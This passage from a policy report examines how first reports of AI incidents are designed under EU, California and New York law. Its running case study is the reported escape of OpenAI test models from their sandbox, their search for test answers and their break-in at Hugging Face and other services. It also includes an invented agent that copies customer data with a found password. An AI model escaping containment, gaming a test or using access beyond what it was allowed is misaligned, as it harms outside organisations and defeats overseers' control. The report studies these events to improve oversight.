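Suppose the share of first reports in which the vehicle's pre-crash movement was unknown fell from 30 to 15 percent for the most serious crashes after the change, and from 25 to 20 percent for air-bag crashes. The first group would have improved by 15 percentage points and the second by 5, so the difference of about 10 points could be attributed to the longer deadline.

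Other factors could still distort that estimate. NHTSA shortened the form at the same time, and it now requires a five-day report only when a vehicle strikes a vulnerable road user, not whenever one is involved. One large company could also have filed a batch of late reports. To catch errors that nobody corrected, researchers would have to check a sample of the reports against police records or video.

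## Designing the first report for AI incidents

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have set deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days for reporting AI incidents, with very few reports to learn from. No regulator appears to have published a first report on an AI incident. The cyber and vehicle filings are therefore the best available guide to what a developer will know at the deadline, although AI incidents differ from cyber and vehicle incidents in ways that affect the form.

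### What the AI rules require

The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. The first, in Article 73, covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. The provider (the company that develops the system) must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it. The deadline is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a serious incident that breaks the law in a way that harms people across several countries.

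Article 73(5) lets the provider file an incomplete first report if that is the only way to meet the deadline. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) adds that a provider should file an initial report if it can't tell after two days whether a disruption is irreversible. The Commission therefore wants reports of some incidents before anyone knows whether they meet the legal definition, much as NHTSA wants reports of alleged crashes.

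Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has no practical effect yet. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. This law is in force, unlike the similarly named proposal to extend the GDPR's deadline. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* also postpones the rules that decide which systems are high-risk.

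Article 55 already matters. Since August 2025 it has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's department for enforcing the Act. The details are in a voluntary code of practice, described in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The first report should cover seven items:

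- the dates of the incident
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the evidence of its involvement
- the provider's response
- any recommendation to the authorities

A provider can leave the root cause and any related patterns, such as near misses, for a later report. If it lacks a fact, it must record that the fact is missing. It then updates the report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days after that.

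The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The template seems to have no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, since act legal remarks that one would expect it to have one. The Commission issued a separate draft template for high-risk systems with its guidance and took comments on it until 7 November 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists five sections in the high-risk template, starting with administrative information and data about the system.

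California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires much less. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report must include four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a "critical safety incident", a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The law doesn't mention incomplete reports, but reports this short hardly need such a provision. A developer that learns more later "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to.

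New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The GDPR also sets a 72-hour deadline, but the RAISE Act's may work more like the SEC's. Berman and Oberfield (2025) wrote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that the 72 hours start once the developer has determined that an incident has occurred. If the final version, signed in March 2026, kept that trigger, a developer could investigate for three weeks and still have three days to file.

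Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary.

| | In force | Deadline | First report contains | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Formally since August 2026, in practice from December 2027 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Five sections in the draft template | Incomplete report expressly allowed |
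| EU code of practice (Article 55) | Duty since August 2025; code voluntary | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | Seven items | Expressly allowed if the provider records the gap |
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Four answers | Not mentioned; amendment optional |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | Little more than a date and a summary | A new state office could address this in its rules |

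### How the account of one AI incident changed

The fullest public example of a revised first account is a voluntary disclosure by Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026, the company disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems and wrote that the model behind the agent was "still not known", as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

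Five days later, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own models had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking abilities. The models had escaped from the sandbox, a closed test environment, and searched for the answers to the test. The following week, Hugging Face published a 23-page report and OpenAI added seven points to its post, according to Fortune (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who | What was new |
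|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken in; model not known |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The models had also used four accounts on four other services; they had escaped through a flaw in the software Artifactory |
| 26 August | METR, an AI research institute | About 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days |

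OpenAI's July updates are additions under the test used earlier for SEC filings, because none of them shows that a sentence in the first post was false. The number of agents is harder to classify. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had previously believed that there were one or two. OpenAI had given no number, but its first post referred to "an AI agent", which a reader could easily have taken to mean only one. If a form had asked about scale, OpenAI would have had to give an estimate or admit that it didn't have one.

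OpenAI dated its updates and placed them above the original text. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that silently changing a claim would be a failure of public reporting, but that updates like these are not. Dubach is right, so the HHS breach portal, which overwrites old figures, is a poor model for AI reports. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some gaps in OpenAI's account remained even after its technical report of 26 August.

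California didn't require any of this. Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can judge deception or risk without the information a report is meant to produce. New York's law uses the same definition, so its shorter deadline probably wouldn't have produced a report either.

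Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident. They think the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

### Which answers to expect by the deadline

The mandatory AI reports are not public, so any sorting of their fields is a forecast. The forecast below is based on the cyber and vehicle filings and checked against the Hugging Face breach.

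| Answer | Fields on an AI form | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Usually known at once | When and how the developer learned of the incident; the model; internal or public use; safeguards switched on; first response | The European draft form has no provisional answer for awareness or discovery; OpenAI's first post covered most of these fields |
| Usually revised | Start and end dates; people, accounts and organisations affected; severity; kinds of data | Change Healthcare's count; stolen data that companies described only in an 8-K/A; the 700 agents |
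| Often never filled | Root cause; effects on other organisations' systems; anything in deleted logs | Injury severity in Level 2 crashes; Twitter's missing logs |

The EU code fits this pattern fairly well because it leaves the root cause for later. But it includes the chain of events in the first report, which could tempt a developer to guess at the cause. A developer can often list the steps (the agent left the sandbox, reached the internet and entered a server) well before it knows why the agent took them. The template should make clear that listing the steps is enough for the first report.

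California's form has the opposite problem. To explain why an incident qualifies, a developer must already have judged its severity, which is one of the answers most likely to change.

A single date field isn't enough either. The agents attacked over six days, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* places the escape in late July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. The EDPB's draft breach form avoids such confusion by asking separately when the breach began, when it ended and when the filer became aware of it. It also has a box for marking dates as estimates, and asks how the filer arrived at them. An AI incident form could let filers mark every number as an estimate in the same way and ask how they arrived at it.

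The first report should have a separate field for safeguards. Arnold and Llerena list questions about the breach that a state report would probably leave unanswered, such as how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the models had, and whether anything similar had happened before. A developer may need weeks to answer the last question, but it knows on the first day which safeguards it had switched off. OpenAI said in its first post that it had run the test without the filters that normally block hacking. Knowing this helps a regulator judge whether the public could get the same behaviour from a released model.

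### A fleet or a private car?

A developer that runs its model on its own servers is like the operator of a driverless-taxi fleet. If it keeps logs, it can look up what the user asked, which version of the model answered and what the model did. A developer whose model runs on its customers' computers is more like a maker of Level 2 cars, which may first learn of a crash from a lawyer.

The European Commission's draft is meant to close that gap. An organisation that uses a high-risk system (a "deployer" in the AI Act) must inform the provider of a serious incident within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. A company that uses someone else's recruitment software could therefore have to write the first report on a system it can't inspect.

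Hugging Face detected the breach of its systems and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the breach to its own testing, KQED reported. This should have been an easy case for the fleet model, because OpenAI was running its own models in its own test environment. OpenAI writes that its security team discovered the activity internally. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI noticed something odd before it knew where the activity had led. As with Tesla's late reports, collecting data doesn't help a company meet a deadline until someone understands the data.

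OpenAI also depended on the victim for some of the information. A taxi's cameras film the van it hits. A developer's logs may show the commands that an agent sent to another company's server, but that company can better work out what it has lost. The harm field will often be the weakest part of a hosted developer's first report, whereas fleets report injuries comparatively well.

AI incidents may also be harder for the people affected to notice than most crashes of either kind. One of the Commission's examples of a serious incident is a credit-scoring system that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods. No single rejected applicant can see that pattern, and the provider may find it only in statistics months later. The provider will then be able to identify the model confidently in its first report, but will not have a reliable start date.

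One fault can also affect many users at once, because every copy of a model has it. This is partly true of cars that share software, but each crash is still a separate event. An AI report needs a field for whether the fault could affect other customers, even if the developer can only answer "not yet known".

The evidence is also easier to destroy. A developer can replace a faulty model within minutes, whereas a wrecked car usually remains available for inspection. Under Article 73(6), a provider must inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft mentions software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files. A provider that wants to test a fix on the affected system on the second day may therefore have to contact the authorities first, 13 days before its report is due. OpenAI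 took a sensible approach to containing its unreleased model while preserving it, by deactivating and encrypting the model and restricting researchers' access to it.

Unlike a crash recorder, a model can produce a false account of its own actions. A first report should therefore state whether the evidence comes from the model's own explanations or from separate logs.

### A first report and its first revision

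Suppose the intruder in the invented taxi company's booking system was an AI agent. A developer hosts the agent for a customer, a travel-data firm, which had told the agent to collect taxi prices. On 14 May 2026 the agent found a password online and used it to copy the taxi company's customer file. On Monday 15 June the taxi company traces the connection to the developer's servers and emails the developer.

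The developer follows the EU code and treats the incident as a serious cybersecurity breach, so its first report is due by Saturday 20 June. It files on Friday 19 June and sends its first revision four weeks later.

| Field | First report, 19 June | First revision, 17 July |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer learned | Known: email from the taxi company on 15 June | No change |
| Model and safeguards | Known: public model, usual safeguards on | No change |
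| Date of the intrusion | Estimated: mid-May, from the taxi company's logs | Known: 14 May, from the developer's billing records |
| People affected | Estimated: at most 140,000, from the taxi company | Estimated: about 125,000, after the taxi company removed duplicates |
| Other organisations affected | Not yet known: search of similar sessions to finish by 10 July | Known: one hotel chain |
| How the agent got in | Withheld: until the taxi company has changed its passwords | Known: a password in publicly posted code |
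| Why the agent used the password | Not yet known: customer may have a record of the session | Cannot be determined: no log survives |
| Response | Known: customer's agent stopped, deletion of logs suspended | Known: agents blocked from using passwords they find |

The developer deletes its session logs after 30 days, so it lost the most useful one on 13 June, two days before the email arrived. A duty to keep session logs for longer might have preserved it, but no change to the reporting deadline would have. According to act legal, the Commission wants providers to track relevant information before an incident happens, because much of it disappears by the time they hear of one.

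When a developer marks an answer as "known", the AI Office can act on it at once. For example, it could ask other developers that week whether their agents also use passwords they come across. The developer is fully answerable for the statement, so it should mark an answer as known only if someone has checked it. Under New York's law, a false statement can lead to a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

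An estimate lets the regulator judge how urgent the case is. The developer should state the estimate's source and, where possible, whether the figure is more likely to rise or fall. For example, "at most 140,000" indicates that the figure will probably fall. This adds one sentence to the report, and journalists may quote the number without it.

If the developer answers "not yet known", the regulator can set a deadline for the answer and ask who might have it. In the example, that would be the travel-data firm, and an official who wrote to the firm in June might have saved a record that was gone by July. By giving this answer, the developer commits itself to following up and creates evidence against itself if one of its engineers already knew, as Cruise's staff did.

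When a company marks an answer "withheld", the regulator knows the answer exists and can accept the delay or insist on an answer. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, the AI Office can request information in two ways from a company whose AI system is built on its own general-purpose model. The company may decline a simple request, but any reply must be correct and not misleading. If the AI Office asks by formal decision, it can also seek a fine for an incomplete answer.

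A developer that marks a field as "withheld" has to give a reason and can expect questions. Without this option, though, it would have to describe a security hole before it was fixed or leave the field blank, which would look as if it didn't know the answer. The form should also distinguish withholding from redaction, which hides an answer only from the public.

### The case against copying these forms

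Detailed forms take time from people trying to stop the incident. Under the EU code, a developer must cover seven items within days and update them every four weeks. Arnold and Llerena suggest a bare notice when rapid reporting would interfere with the response, followed by a fuller report once the incident is over or when officials ask for one.

A bare notice works well if the developer can contain the incident alone, but less well if there are other victims who don't know yet. In July the agents also compromised a customer of the technology company Modal Labs, according to a Reuters report listed in the AI Incident Database. A reasonable middle option would be to require only the fields that are usually known at once, plus one on whether others may be affected, and let the filer mark everything else as not yet known. This would take little longer to file than a bare notice.

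Overlapping laws add to developers' work. The EU's main cybersecurity law, NIS2, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification. In some sectors that already have equivalent reporting duties, the European Commission's draft would require Article 73 reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, but it leaves other overlaps for later. California can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of its own if it finds the federal rule at least equivalent. If authorities agreed on the fields, developers could send the same answers to all of them, which would probably help more than agreeing on deadlines.

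Developers also have reason to worry about legal exposure. The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since questioned both companies. Both had disclosed incidents publicly, and a competitor's lawyers could easily conclude that disclosure led to the investigation, though these facts don't show that it did.

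Arnold and Llerena make the same point about voluntary reporting in general, which draws more scrutiny to companies that report than to those that don't. A wider duty to report would reduce that disadvantage, which may be one reason OpenAI has asked California for a tougher law. According to Berman and Oberfield, filers in New York can qualify a report by separating what they controlled from what others controlled, which gives them some protection of a different kind.

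Markings could make the exposure worse if filers overuse them. A cautious lawyer might label every answer "estimated", and the regulator would then be unable to tell which answers were uncertain. The regulator could detect overuse by comparing first reports with revisions. If a developer's estimates never change, it probably knew more than it admitted or never rechecked them.

The objection about public counts is harder to answer. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The first summary could show no incidents for the year in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and many readers would take that as good news. The Next Web reports that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta didn't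 trigger the law either.

A broader rule would increase the number of reported incidents, but that number would be just as hard to interpret. The Hugging Face breach could count as one incident, as five if each outside account is counted separately, or as 700 if each agent is counted separately. The EU code lets providers group similar incidents, so two careful companies could report the same events as one incident or as a dozen.

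Unofficial counts are biased too, because they rely heavily on news reports. A rising total may mean only that journalists are paying more attention. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) identified 9,001 AI incidents since 2016 in three public databases, and about two thirds came from a monitor that works from news reports. Of the 1,901 cases they could match with companies' securities filings, the companies had reported fewer than 2 percent.

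Even a complete count of incidents wouldn't show which model is safer. As *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* argues, a model with more users has more chances to fail, so it may have more incidents without being less reliable. Researchers can at least divide car crashes by miles driven, but AI has no agreed equivalent, since a single request can produce one sentence of text or a week of work by an agent.

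California could make its summary less misleading by also publishing how many reports fell below the threshold. Cal OES should receive some of these reports, because its reporting portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, is open to the public as well as to developers. For any figure on harm, the office could give a range and state how many of the underlying answers were still estimates.
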